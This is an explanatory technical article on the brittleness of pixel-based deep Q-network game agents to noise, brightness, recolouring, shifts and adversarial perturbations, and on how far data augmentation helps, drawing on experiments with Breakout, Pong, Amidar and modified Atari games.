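# Brittleness of pixel-based deep Q-networks to small changes in observations, and whether data augmentation fixes it

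## How a deep Q-network acts on pixels, and what counts as a small change

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes screen images as input and estimates the reward that will follow each possible action. The program playing the game takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind introduced the method in 2013, and its larger 2015 version was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of Atari video games. A DQN that plays well can still fail when the image gets slightly brighter, noisier or displaced, or when someone alters a few well-chosen pixels, even though nothing in the game has changed. The usual remedy is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images while keeping the recorded action and reward the same. Whether it works depends on what counts as a small change and on what "robust" means, since researchers use the word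 in at least three different ways.

### States, actions and Q-values

DQN is a reinforcement learning method, in which an agent (here the program that plays the game) learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the game is in a state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the game moves to a new state s′. The return is the total reward over one episode, which for most video games is the final score.

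A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the estimated total discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. "Discounted" means that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 in DQN). An agent with a table of correct Q-values could play perfectly by looking up the current state and taking the action with the largest value. Atari games have far too many states for a table, so DQN approximates the values with a network.

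Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network towards a one-step target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the agent earns a reward of 1, the network's estimate for the best next action is 2.00, and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.00 = 2.98. If the network's estimate for the action just taken was 2.50, it was 0.48 too low, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of that error.

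Part of the network's training target is computed from its own estimates, so its errors can compound. Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks sometimes diverged for this kind of reason. DQN has two safeguards. The first, experience replay, stores each step (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a large memory and trains the network on random draws from it. Random draws break up runs of nearly identical consecutive screens, and they keep an agent that has drifted to the left of the screen from training only on left-hand screens. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the 2015 system, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off. The second safeguard is the target network, a copy of the network that computes max Q(s′, a′) with weights that stay frozen between occasional refreshes. The 2015 system refreshed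 this copy every 10,000 updates; the 2013 system did not have one.

During training, DQN replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings work across games with very different scoring. Its Q-values are therefore measured in clipped rewards, not game points.

### From the screen to the network

The Atari games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) distinguish the screen from the true state. The screen is an image of 210 by 160 pixels that the emulator redraws 60 times a second, and the true state is the 1,024 bits of console memory. This separation makes the games convenient for robustness tests, because an experimenter can alter the picture without changing the memory and be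 certain that the game itself is the same.

The standard set-up repeats each chosen action for four frames, merges neighbouring frames to remove flicker, converts the result to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives a stack of the latest four as its observation. Each picture stays in the stack for four decisions, so a glitch in one can affect four choices in a row.

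DeepMind's 2015 network, published in *Nature*, processes the stack with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves each time.

| Layer | Settings | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 |
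| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 |
| Output | one unit per action | 4 to 18 Q-values |

Every layer except the last sets negative values to zero. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by 256 units, and "DQN" alone may refer to either network in a paper. The strides of 4 and 2 reduce computation, but if the image shifts by one pixel, the filters are applied at different points in its content.

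### The action gap

The agent's action depends only on how the Q-values rank. The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values is called the action gap. Suppose the two best actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.98, so the gap is 0.02. A change to the picture that adds 0.50 to both values leaves the action the same. A change that lowers the higher value by 0.01 and raises the other by 0.01 produces a tie, and any larger shift in those directions reverses their order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the distance between a DQN's behaviour on the original and altered observations as 0 if the top action is the same and 1 if it is not.

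Small action gaps are to be expected in Atari games because each decision lasts only four frames, a fifteenth of a second, and rarely makes much difference to the score. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) constructed a two-state problem with a gap of ε in which an error of ε in the Q-values can turn the best behaviour into the worst. They then changed DQN's learning rule to lower each action's target by a fraction of the difference between its value and the best action's. In one recorded game of Space Invaders, the new rule gave markedly larger gaps than ordinary DQN.

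Their concern was estimation error, and a wide gap between action values is not enough to protect against altered pictures. Multiplying every output of a network by ten makes all the gaps ten times larger, but it also makes the effect of every disturbance ten times larger, so the agent acts exactly as before. The gap has to be large relative to how much a change in the picture shifts it.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap between action values makes a wrong choice more likely but also less harmful. In the example, taking the second-best action loses 0.02 of discounted reward, if the estimates are right. That holds for an isolated mistake, because the 0.98 assumes good play afterwards, which may not happen if the disturbance is on every frame. A disturbance can also raise the estimated value of a much worse action, since it changes the estimates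 and not the real consequences.

### Measuring the size of a change

Each frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so four frames make 28,224 input values. Researchers usually scale these so that black is 0 and white is 1. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

The simplest measure of a change is the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list this count (L0) together with the ordinary Euclidean distance (l2) and the largest change to any single value (l-infinity). The l1 distance, which *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) also defines, adds up the absolute changes. These measures can disagree completely about which of two changes is the smaller:

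- Turning one value from black to white changes 1 of 28,224 values. Its l1 size is 1 and its l-infinity size is 1, the maximum possible.
- Brightening every value by one grey step changes all 28,224. Its l1 size is about 111, yet its l-infinity size is only 0.0039.

The percentage depends on whether you measure a change against one frame or the whole stack. One pixel is 0.014% of a frame, while one value is only 0.0035% of the four-frame stack. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a single pixel as about 0.01% of the state, which fits either one pixel as a share of one frame or the same pixel in all four frames as a share of the stack. It also matters whether the experimenter alters the original screen or the shrunken picture, because one pixel of the shrunken picture corresponds to nearly five of the screen's 33,600.

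In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared different types of limit by setting each to the size, in its own norm, of a change of ε in every input value. For ε = 0.001, the l-infinity limit lets every value move by 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey step and disappears when the picture is rounded back to 8 bits. The matching l1 limit is 0.001 × 28,224 input values, or about 28, which is enough to flip 28 values from black to white. Nobody could see the l-infinity change, but the l1 change can be plainly visible, so a result that gives ε without the type of limit is close to uninterpretable.

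None of these measures works well for movement. Shifting a white ball on a black background by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, the largest possible l-infinity change, though a person would barely notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. It makes more sense to measure shifts in pixels of displacement.

### Noise, worst cases and real changes to the game

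A perturbation is any change to the observation that doesn't alter the underlying game state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a wrong GPS reading. The car hits a wall because it plans its route from the wrong position, while its actual position is unaffected by the error.

A corruption, such as noise, blur or a brightness change, is not chosen to do harm. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching for a change that makes the agent act badly, often using the network's gradients. Suppose, for simplicity, that the difference between the top two Q-values depends equally on each of the 28,224 inputs. If every input moves by the same small amount in the harmful direction, all 28,224 effects add up. If each direction is random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √28,224 = 168 times the effect of one input. The adversarial change is therefore about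 168 times as strong as the random one. Real networks are more complicated, but this shows why a DQN that tolerates random noise may still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same per-pixel size.

Some changes alter the game itself rather than only the observation. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied a cooking game in which they put an onion or a dish on an empty counter before play began. They measured the size of the change by the number of placements, not by pixels. The best action may well be different after such a change, so an agent that acts differently is not necessarily making a mistake. Perturbing only the observation does not change the best action in the true state.

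Whether a change affects only the image is clear from the emulator's memory, but less clear to a person looking at the screen. One of the perturbations that Huang and colleagues found for Pong draws a fake ball below the real one. It meets the definition of a perturbation because the console memory is untouched, but a person who saw only that picture might miss the real ball too.

### Three meanings of "robust"

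Sometimes "robust" means that training reliably reaches a good return, without collapsing and without new tuning for each game. Mnih and colleagues used the word this way in 2013 when they called their approach robust because the same settings worked on seven games. They measured performance on unaltered screens.

Robustness can also mean tolerance of ordinary image changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines this for image classifiers as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The equivalent for a DQN is its average return over such corruptions.

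Resistance to worst-case changes is measured by the lowest return that any perturbation within a fixed limit can cause, rather than by the average return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses this setting, with an adversary that may move each input by at most ε at every step. A failed attack does not establish the minimum, because a better search might find a perturbation that lowers the return further. Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that much of the literature treats this as the only meaning of robustness.

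Robustness to one kind of small change guarantees little about robustness to another. An agent that withstands every perturbation of up to one grey step per pixel (1/255 of the range) will also withstand random noise within that limit. But this result doesn't cover a brightness increase of a tenth of the range, which moves most pixels by more than 25 grey steps.

Much of the evidence on augmentation comes from other algorithms and other tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk, in which the agent sets continuous motor commands. Soft actor-critic (SAC), often used for these tasks, trains one network to produce actions and others to estimate their Q-values, with a bonus for varied actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, using freshly collected episodes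 and discouraging large changes in any one update. A slightly altered picture may change a continuous motor command only slightly, whereas a DQN either keeps its action or switches to a different one. A result for SAC on a walking figure is therefore at best weak evidence about DQN on Pong.

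## Testing with noise, brightness changes and altered game screens

In the simplest robustness test, researchers stop a trained agent's learning, alter every image the emulator sends to the network, let the agent play some full games, and compare its average return with its average on unaltered images.

Checking how often the agent changes its action on a set of recorded screens is quicker than playing full games, but it doesn't measure how those changes affect later play. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One wrong move leaves the paddle in the wrong place, so the next screens are less familiar to the agent and it may miss the ball.

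The agent should make the same proportion of random moves on the original and altered screens (5% is usual for DQN). The tester also needs the score of an agent that plays entirely at random, since random play often earns some points. Noise can change with every frame or stay fixed for a whole game. Brightness that changes from frame to frame also disturbs the differences between the four stacked frames, unlike a constant increase in brightness.

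### Breakout under noise and through a webcam

Tow, Shirazi and colleagues, in *A Robustness Analysis of Deep Q Networks*, ran this test at Queensland University of Technology because they wanted to know whether DQN could cope with a robot's camera. They trained two agents on Breakout with DeepMind's 2015 network and settings. The ordinary agent trained on unaltered screens, while the noise-trained agent saw every screen with three corruptions at once:

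- Salt-and-pepper noise turned 2% of the pixels white or black.
- A random number between −0.25 and 0.25, the same for the whole picture, raised or lowered the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A Gaussian blur with a 5 × 5 kernel mixed each pixel with its neighbours.

Each agent then played 30 games on unaltered screens, 30 with the simulated noise, and 30 through a low-cost webcam pointed at a monitor. The researchers lined up the webcam so the game exactly filled its view, and cropped its images to the usual 210 by 160 pixels. Neither agent had trained on webcam images.

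| Agent | Pictures | Mean score (± standard deviation) | Retained score | Retained, minus random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 284.4 (± 130.0) | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Simulated noise | 1.0 (± 2.2) | 0.4% | −0.2% |
| Ordinary | Webcam | 2.5 (± 4.4) | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Noise-trained | Unaltered | 29.6 (± 11.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Noise-trained | Simulated noise | 29.4 (± 9.9) | 99.3% | 99.3% |
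| Noise-trained | Webcam | 10.7 (± 5.6) | 36.1% | 32.3% |

Random play scores 1.7 in Breakout, so the ordinary agent did no better than random play under noise and about as well as random play through the webcam. Its median score was 0 in both conditions. Tow and colleagues found that even without the full noise recipe, raising every colour value by 0.1 was enough to reduce DQN to chance level.

The brightness result probably comes from the network's first layer. Each filter multiplies 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If every input rises by 0.1, the sum at each of the filter's 400 positions changes by 0.1 times the total of the filter's weights. Only a filter whose weights add up to zero is unaffected. Ordinary training on Breakout does not specifically push that total toward zero, because the background is the same black in every picture.

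The researchers also connected the noise-trained agent to a Baxter robot, which viewed the game through the webcam and pressed the left or right side of a keyboard. It played for 30 minutes and matched the webcam-only performance. The robot's slow arms did not hurt its performance because the emulator waited for each key press and the "no action" command bypassed the robot. The demonstration shows that the agent can work with a physical camera and keyboard, but it adds little to the webcam games as a test of robustness.

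### What the retained score hides

The retained score is the return under a perturbation divided by the same agent's return without it. For the noise-trained agent and the webcam:

10.7 / 29.6 = 36.1%

Tow and colleagues report 36.4%, because they divide by 29.4, the agent's score under the noise it trained on.

Some of those 10.7 points would have come from random moves anyway. Subtracting the random score from both numbers gives:

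(10.7 − 1.7) / (29.6 − 1.7) = 9.0 / 27.9 = 32.3%

Subtracting the random-play score makes little difference here, but it can change the conclusion for a weak agent. Suppose an agent scores 5.0 on clean pictures and 1.7 on altered ones. It retains 34% of its score, close to the noise-trained agent's 36%. But if random play also scores 1.7, the corrected figure is 0%.

Neither version shows how much noise training lowered the agent's score on unaltered screens. There, the noise-trained agent scored 29.6 and the ordinary agent 284.4, a difference of 90%. A retained score is a percentage of the agent's own clean score, so the same webcam score gives a higher percentage when the clean score is low. The ordinary agent would have matched the noise-trained agent's 10.7 points through the webcam by retaining just 3.8% of its clean score. The comparison of 36% with 1% is therefore correct but misleading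 unless the absolute returns are reported with it. Noise training raised the score through the webcam by 8.2 points per game and lowered it on clean screens by 254.8.

The 8.2-point difference is probably not due to chance in the test games, since its standard error is about 1.3 points with 30 games per condition. But the comparison is between one ordinary network and one noise-trained network, and two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different agents, an uncertainty that more test games would not remove.

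Tow and colleagues attribute the noise-trained agent's low score without noise to too little training. Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball into the space above, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks without further help from the player. The ordinary agent had just discovered this strategy, and DeepMind's agent, which trained for longer and scored 401.2, had mastered it. The noise-trained agent had only learned to keep the ball in play, but Tow and colleagues believe it would eventually have found the tunnel strategy too.

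This is plausible because noise makes one game state look like many different ones, so the network needs more examples to learn the same thing. The noise-trained agent did converge more slowly. The researchers also noticed that agents could learn new strategies after their average Q-values had levelled off, so a flat training curve didn't mean that learning was over. However, they did not run the longer training. It is also unclear whether the tunnel strategy would work with webcam input, since it may need more precise paddle control than keeping the ball in play.

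A simpler check would be to test an early copy of the ordinary agent through the webcam, taken from the point in training when it also scored about 30 on clean screens. If that copy also scored around 10 through the webcam, the noise training would have achieved very little. If it scored 2, the noise training would have made the agent more tolerant of altered images, and the remaining question would be how much extra training time this requires.

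### Training on one corruption and testing on another

The results of training on the combined noise don't show which part of it helped, so Tow and colleagues trained six more agents, all with a video of moving people around the edge of the game screen. Two had only the video, which ran independently of the game for one agent and restarted with each new game for the other. The other four each had one additional change: a random position for the game screen, blur, salt-and-pepper noise or brightness changes.

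They then tested four of these agents on each corruption at increasing strengths. Each score is relative to the agent's score in its own training condition, not its score on clean images.

| Trained on | Blur | Salt-and-pepper noise | Brightness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | Slight tolerance | Below 20% of training score at 2% noise | Failed at any change |
| Blur, one fixed strength | Worked near the training strength, failed on sharp images | Less robust than the noise-trained agent | Failed at any change |
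| Salt-and-pepper, 6% of pixels | Slight tolerance | Most robust, and better with slightly less noise than in training | Failed at any change |
| Brightness, −0.25 to 0.25 | Clearly better than the others | Below 20% of training score at 2% noise | Most robust |

Training mostly helped with the corruption the agent had trained on, except that the brightness-trained agent also performed better under blur. Blur training did not protect against brightness changes.

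The strangest result is that the blur-trained agent failed on sharp images, which contain more information than blurred ones. It had never seen a sharp image of the game, because every training image was blurred by the same amount. The brightness-trained agent, by contrast, saw a range of changes, including some close to zero. An obvious precaution is to vary the strength of the alteration during training and to include some unaltered images.

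That can't be the full explanation, because the first noise-trained agent also saw a fixed blur on every training image and still scored 29.6 on sharp ones. Perhaps the random brightness changes in its training kept the network from depending on exact pixel values. The brightness-trained agent's tolerance of blur is consistent with this, but testing it would require an agent trained the same way without brightness changes.

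Anyone repeating the blur test could misread the blur setting. The stated standard deviation is 0.25, with a 9 × 9 kernel. If that meant 0.25 pixels, each neighbouring pixel would have about 0.03% of the centre pixel's weight and the blur would be practically invisible, yet the researchers chose strengths that a person would notice. The 0.25 is probably a fraction of the kernel's width, which makes the standard deviation about 2.25 pixels.

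The agent with the randomly placed game screen learned nothing. On every frame, the 210 by 160 game screen jumped to a new position inside a 400 by 304 picture, so the four stacked pictures could show the game in four different places. This mixed up the ball's movement with the screen's. It is much harsher than moving the picture by a few pixels, so the agent's failure is weak evidence about whether small random shifts would help.

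### Noise and inverted colours in Pong

*Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (Hsu, Shen and Chen, 2018) reports a second DQN test. An agent trained on Pong for 10 million frames played 10 games on each of two altered versions. It scored −20.9 with inverted colours, where black and white are swapped, and −15.9 with Gaussian noise (a random amount added to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 15, presumably out of 255 grey levels).

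Pong scores run from −21, when the opponent wins every point, to 21. Dividing one score by another makes no sense when either can be negative, so the random-play score must be subtracted from both first. In DeepMind's 2015 results, random play scored −20.7. An agent that scores 20 on clean pictures and −15.9 on altered ones would have a retained score of (−15.9 + 20.7) / (20 + 20.7) = 12%. The score with inverted colours is indistinguishable from random play.

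Inversion changes pixel values a great deal, so it is reasonable to ask whether an agent should be expected to handle it. A person would have no trouble, because the paddles and ball keep the same shapes and move in the same way. The network was trained only on light objects against a darker background, so its training included no examples showing that the direction of the contrast was irrelevant.

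Hsu and colleagues compared several augmentations, looking for one that changed the picture as much as possible without making Pong too hard to learn. As they made each augmentation stronger, the agent gradually became unable to learn the game. They then trained a DQN with a 30% chance of inverting each screen, which met this standard and made training almost as easy as on ordinary Pong.

The inversion-trained network served mainly as a starting point for further training. On Pong with much heavier noise (standard deviation 50), an agent that started from this network scored higher after the same number of steps than agents that started from an ordinary Pong network or from random weights. This is evidence of faster relearning, but it doesn't show that the network plays well under noise with its weights frozen.

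On inverted Pong, their full method started with a high score, but it also trained the network to produce similar internal features for the two versions of the game. The researchers attribute the good start to the inverted screens in the original training. A network that started from ordinary Pong weights, however, learned inverted Pong less well than one that started from random weights.

### Changing the colour of one object

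Noise and brightness changes affect the whole picture, but an experimenter can also recolour a single object to see what the agent depends on. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) did this in Breakout with ten agents for each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a distribution of returns instead of only the average), PPO and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly).

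The researchers measured the relative change in score over 10 games, where −1 means that the agent lost its whole score and 0 means no change. When they recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN approached −1 during training, while PPO and A2C stayed near 0. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels, and none of the four algorithms scored worse. You therefore can't predict the damage well from the number of changed pixels unless you also know which object they belong to.

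The difference matches a separate measurement of what the networks responded to. Beylier and colleagues traced each network's output back to the pixels that contributed to it and added up the contributions for each object. In DQN and QR-DQN, about 60% came from the bricks, compared with about 20% in PPO and A2C. All four algorithms used the same convolutional network, so network design can't explain the gap. The researchers attribute it partly to experience replay. Their DQN had a replay memory of 100,000 steps, a tenth of the size in DeepMind's 2015 system, so the effect might differ in size in the original.

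This is some of the most direct evidence that pixel brittleness depends on the learning algorithm. DQN's clean score was about 200, and the other three algorithms scored about 400. Low skill does not explain the failures, because QR-DQN was one of the three that scored about 400 and it also failed.

DQN receives only grey levels, so swapping two colours that look different to a person can leave its input unchanged if they have the same grey value. A tester should check that recolouring changes the processed 84 by 84 images before concluding that an agent is robust to a new colour.

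### When the game changes as well

An agent can fail on a slightly different screen for reasons other than pixel brittleness. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player moves around a grid and earns points by travelling along each line segment for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their own editable version of Amidar and trained an improved DQN on it. When they started a game with one line segment already filled in, which changes the state of the game as well as the screen, the agent's reward fell about tenfold.

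This change is tiny on screen and, if anything, puts the player closer to finishing the level. But Witty and colleagues point out that it alters the game itself as well as what the agent sees, because the filled segment no longer gives points.

They also checked that the altered games were not simply harder. An agent trained with one to four segments already filled in reached 77% of the ordinary agent's normal reward, and one trained from random starting positions reached 90%. The ordinary agent did worst on these same two changes, mostly standing still and often finishing the game without completing a segment. Its Q-values also overestimated the reward it would receive.

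A probable cause is that the game was fully deterministic. The player always started in the same place and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so the agent could do well by learning one route. Starting each training game with 50 random moves gave the agent more varied game states and nearly doubled its reward across the altered conditions, without any image augmentation. However, a reward that had fallen tenfold would still be only a fifth of its original level after doubling.

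Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites parts of the console's memory while the game is running, and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. They differ a lot in what they test:

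| Variation | What changes | Does it test the picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes in several games | Colours of objects | Yes |
| Space Invaders, shifted shields | Shields stand 1 or 3 pixels further right | Nearly, but they now block different shots |
| Pong, lazy enemy | The opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | No |
| Freeway, stopped cars | Cars no longer move | No |
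| Kangaroo, no danger | Monkeys and coconuts no longer threaten the player | No |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | The maze has a different layout | No |
| River Raid, restricted fire | The agent can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | No |

HackAtari makes even purely visual changes by altering the game's memory, so checking whether the memory is unchanged can't identify them. It is more useful to check whether the best action in the same position stays the same. Turning the bricks red doesn't change the best action, but stopping the cars may.

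The researchers tested DQN and several other algorithms on about 30 variations of 17 games, with 30 games per agent and at least three random seeds. Every type of agent scored significantly lower overall on the variations than on the originals. The researchers subtracted a random player's score from each result, measuring that score separately for the original and altered games because a simplified game can be easier for a random player too. For example, a chicken that moves at random is more likely to get across a road if the cars are parked.

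The overall drop combines the effects of visual changes and rule changes, so it can't be used to estimate DQN's pixel brittleness. SCoBots had the smallest drop but still lost 20%. Unfamiliar colours or textures can hardly explain that loss, because SCoBots choose actions from information about the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels.

The researchers point to a shortcut that agents can take in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position indicates the ball's height, and earlier experiments had found that agents used it. With the lazy enemy, the paddle stays where it was while the ball keeps moving, so an agent that relies on the paddle will miss even if it sees the screen perfectly. Brightness changes or blur in training would leave the paddle just as reliable a guide as before, so there is no reason to expect them to stop agents from relying on it.

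To show that people handle such variations, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants for 15 games, each with one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The researchers conclude that people adapt far better than the agents. That is surely right for stopped cars, but the comparison somewhat favours people because they could keep learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. The results for single games are also rough because each game had only eight or nine players.

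Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) built a successor to HackAtari, *JAXtari*, by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules and graphics directly. They recommend reporting results separately for simplifications and for changes to visuals, dynamics and rewards, since some modifications alter the goal or the best strategy and make scores hard to compare. In their tests of PPO on 15 games, replacing the graphics of objects while keeping the gameplay broke the pixel-based agents on several games, so PPO's tolerance of recoloured bricks in Breakout evidently doesn't extend to every object in every game.

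## Testing with a shifted picture

Shifting the whole picture a few pixels to one side leaves every colour and shape intact. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so one might expect a DQN to cope with the shift. The webcam experiment on Breakout did not test this, because Tow and colleagues aligned the camera so that the game exactly filled its view.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trace the common belief that these networks ignore position partly to a confusion between equivariance and invariance. A function f is equivariant to shifts if moving the input moves the output with it, f(shift(I)) = shift(f(I)). It is invariant if the output stays the same, f(shift(I)) = f(I). A filter that responds to a ball is equivariant because its response moves with the ball. DQN needs something close to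 invariance, since the best action is usually the same after the whole picture moves. But its strides weaken the equivariance, and its fully connected layer has different weights for different positions.

### From 84 pixels to 7 cells

If a layer's input is W cells wide, and its filters are k cells wide and move s cells at a time, its output is (W − k)/s + 1 cells wide. For DQN's three convolutional layers:

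- (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20
- (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9
- (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7

Each cell in the last map covers a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, and neighbouring patches start 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 pixels apart.

If an object well away from the borders moves 8 pixels to the right, the network's responses to it keep the same values but move two cells in the first map and one cell in each of the other two. After a 4-pixel move, the responses in the first map still shift by exactly one cell, but the second layer's filters advance two cells at a time, so they are applied at different positions relative to the pattern. A 1-pixel move changes the values even in the first map.

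Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, give a one-dimensional example. The filter [1, 0, 1] adds each number to the one two places further on:

| Input | Filter at every position | Filter at every second position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Shifted by 1 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| Shifted by 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

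In the middle column, the same pattern slides along. In the right-hand column, a shift of 2 moves the pattern by one cell, while a shift of 1 replaces its ones with twos. Signal-processing engineers call this aliasing. When samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, the result depends on where they fall.

In two dimensions, a total stride of s gives up to s² different versions of the output. DQN has a total stride of 8, so it has up to 64 versions, and only one shift in 64 moves the last feature map by whole cells. How much the versions differ depends on the picture. Mouton and colleagues point out that skipping positions does little harm where neighbouring values are similar. Atari screens have large flat areas, but the ball in Pong or Breakout is only a pixel or two wide after shrinking, which is the kind of detail that aliasing affects.

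### Separate weights for each location

The last map has 7 × 7 cells with 64 features each, which DQN flattens into a list of 3,136 numbers. Each of the 512 units in the next layer has a separate weight for each number, so that layer has 1,605,632 weights, about 95% of the network's weights.

Suppose one feature responds to the ball with a value of 2.0, and a unit's weight for that feature is 0.30 in one cell and −0.10 in the cell to its right. The ball contributes 0.60 to the unit when it is in the first cell. Shifting the picture 8 pixels to the right moves the response into the second cell, where the feature's value is still 2.0 but the contribution is −0.20. The Q-values therefore change even though the convolutional layers produce the same response to the ball, one cell over.

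The network does not tie those two weights together. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so if a feature was always zero in some cell during training, its weights for that cell still have their random starting values. An object that appears there for the first time has an essentially arbitrary effect on the Q-values.

A tester can check for both aliasing and location-specific weights by shifting all four stacked frames by the same amount for a whole game, and repeating this for shifts of 1 to 8 pixels. The return should partly recover at 8 pixels if aliasing is the main cause of failure, and stay low if the location-specific weights are. A shift of 8 pixels corresponds to 20 rows or about 15 columns on the original screen, so the tester should check that it hasn't pushed a paddle, or anything else that affects the score, out of view.

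### Learning from shifted polygons

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) tested how well Q-networks learn when the picture keeps changing. Its artificial game has eight states and eight actions, and the agent sees each state as a polygon with a different number of sides. The researchers randomly shifted, scaled, rotated or flipped the polygon each time the agent saw it, first using one kind of change at a time and then combinations. They trained DQN, Rainbow (DQN with several later improvements) and A3C, which adjusts action probabilities directly, with ten random seeds each.

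Shifting the picture was the hardest single change for the agents, which surprised the researchers because convolutional networks are supposed to tolerate shifts. DQN's performance fell more than Rainbow's or A3C's. The comparison with Rainbow is fairer, since DQN and Rainbow were both trained for 20,000 steps and A3C for 150,000.

However, there were more possible shifts than possible rotations, scales or flips. When Rajan and colleagues limited the shifts to fewer, more widely spaced positions, DQN improved. The trend was similar but weaker for the other changes. So shifting may have been hardest mainly because it produced the largest number of different pictures. But wider spacing can also happen to match the network's stride, which would reduce aliasing, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

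These scores are average rewards during training with the shifts switched on, so they measure how hard it is to learn from shifted pictures. A DQN trained on unshifted pictures could do better or much worse when tested on shifted ones.

### A trained agent on new screen positions

In *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) tested trained agents on a game in which a grey rectangle moves right along a floor and has to jump over a white obstacle. The screen is 60 by 60 pixels, and the agent has two actions, "right" and "jump". It earns one point for each pixel it moves to the right. Only one jump distance clears the obstacle, and the agent crashes if it jumps one pixel early or late.

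The researchers made 1,271 versions of the game by changing the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle. They trained the agent on 6 versions and tested it on the other 1,265. The agent used double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation of Q-values, with the convolutional network from DeepMind's 2015 system. It solved all 6 training versions but only 36 of the new ones, or 2.8%.

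Moving the obstacle changes the game's state as well as the picture, so this isn't purely a test of a shifted picture. But when the agent has to jump, the screen in a new version is nearly a copy of a training screen, moved sideways or up and down, and the right action is the same. The researchers explain the failure by saying that an agent can get a perfect score in training in two ways. It can learn the distance between the two rectangles, which works in every version, or it can recognise each training version and memorise where on the screen to jump.

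They then placed the game screen at a random position inside a larger black screen of 80 by 80 pixels and trained again. With enough possible positions (they tried up to 441), the agent solved 1,263 of the 1,265 new versions, or 99.8%. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which it had never seen in training. The position stayed fixed throughout each episode, whereas in Tow and colleagues' failed attempt it changed on every frame. This was an early sign that randomly shifted screens might work as training data for Q-learning.

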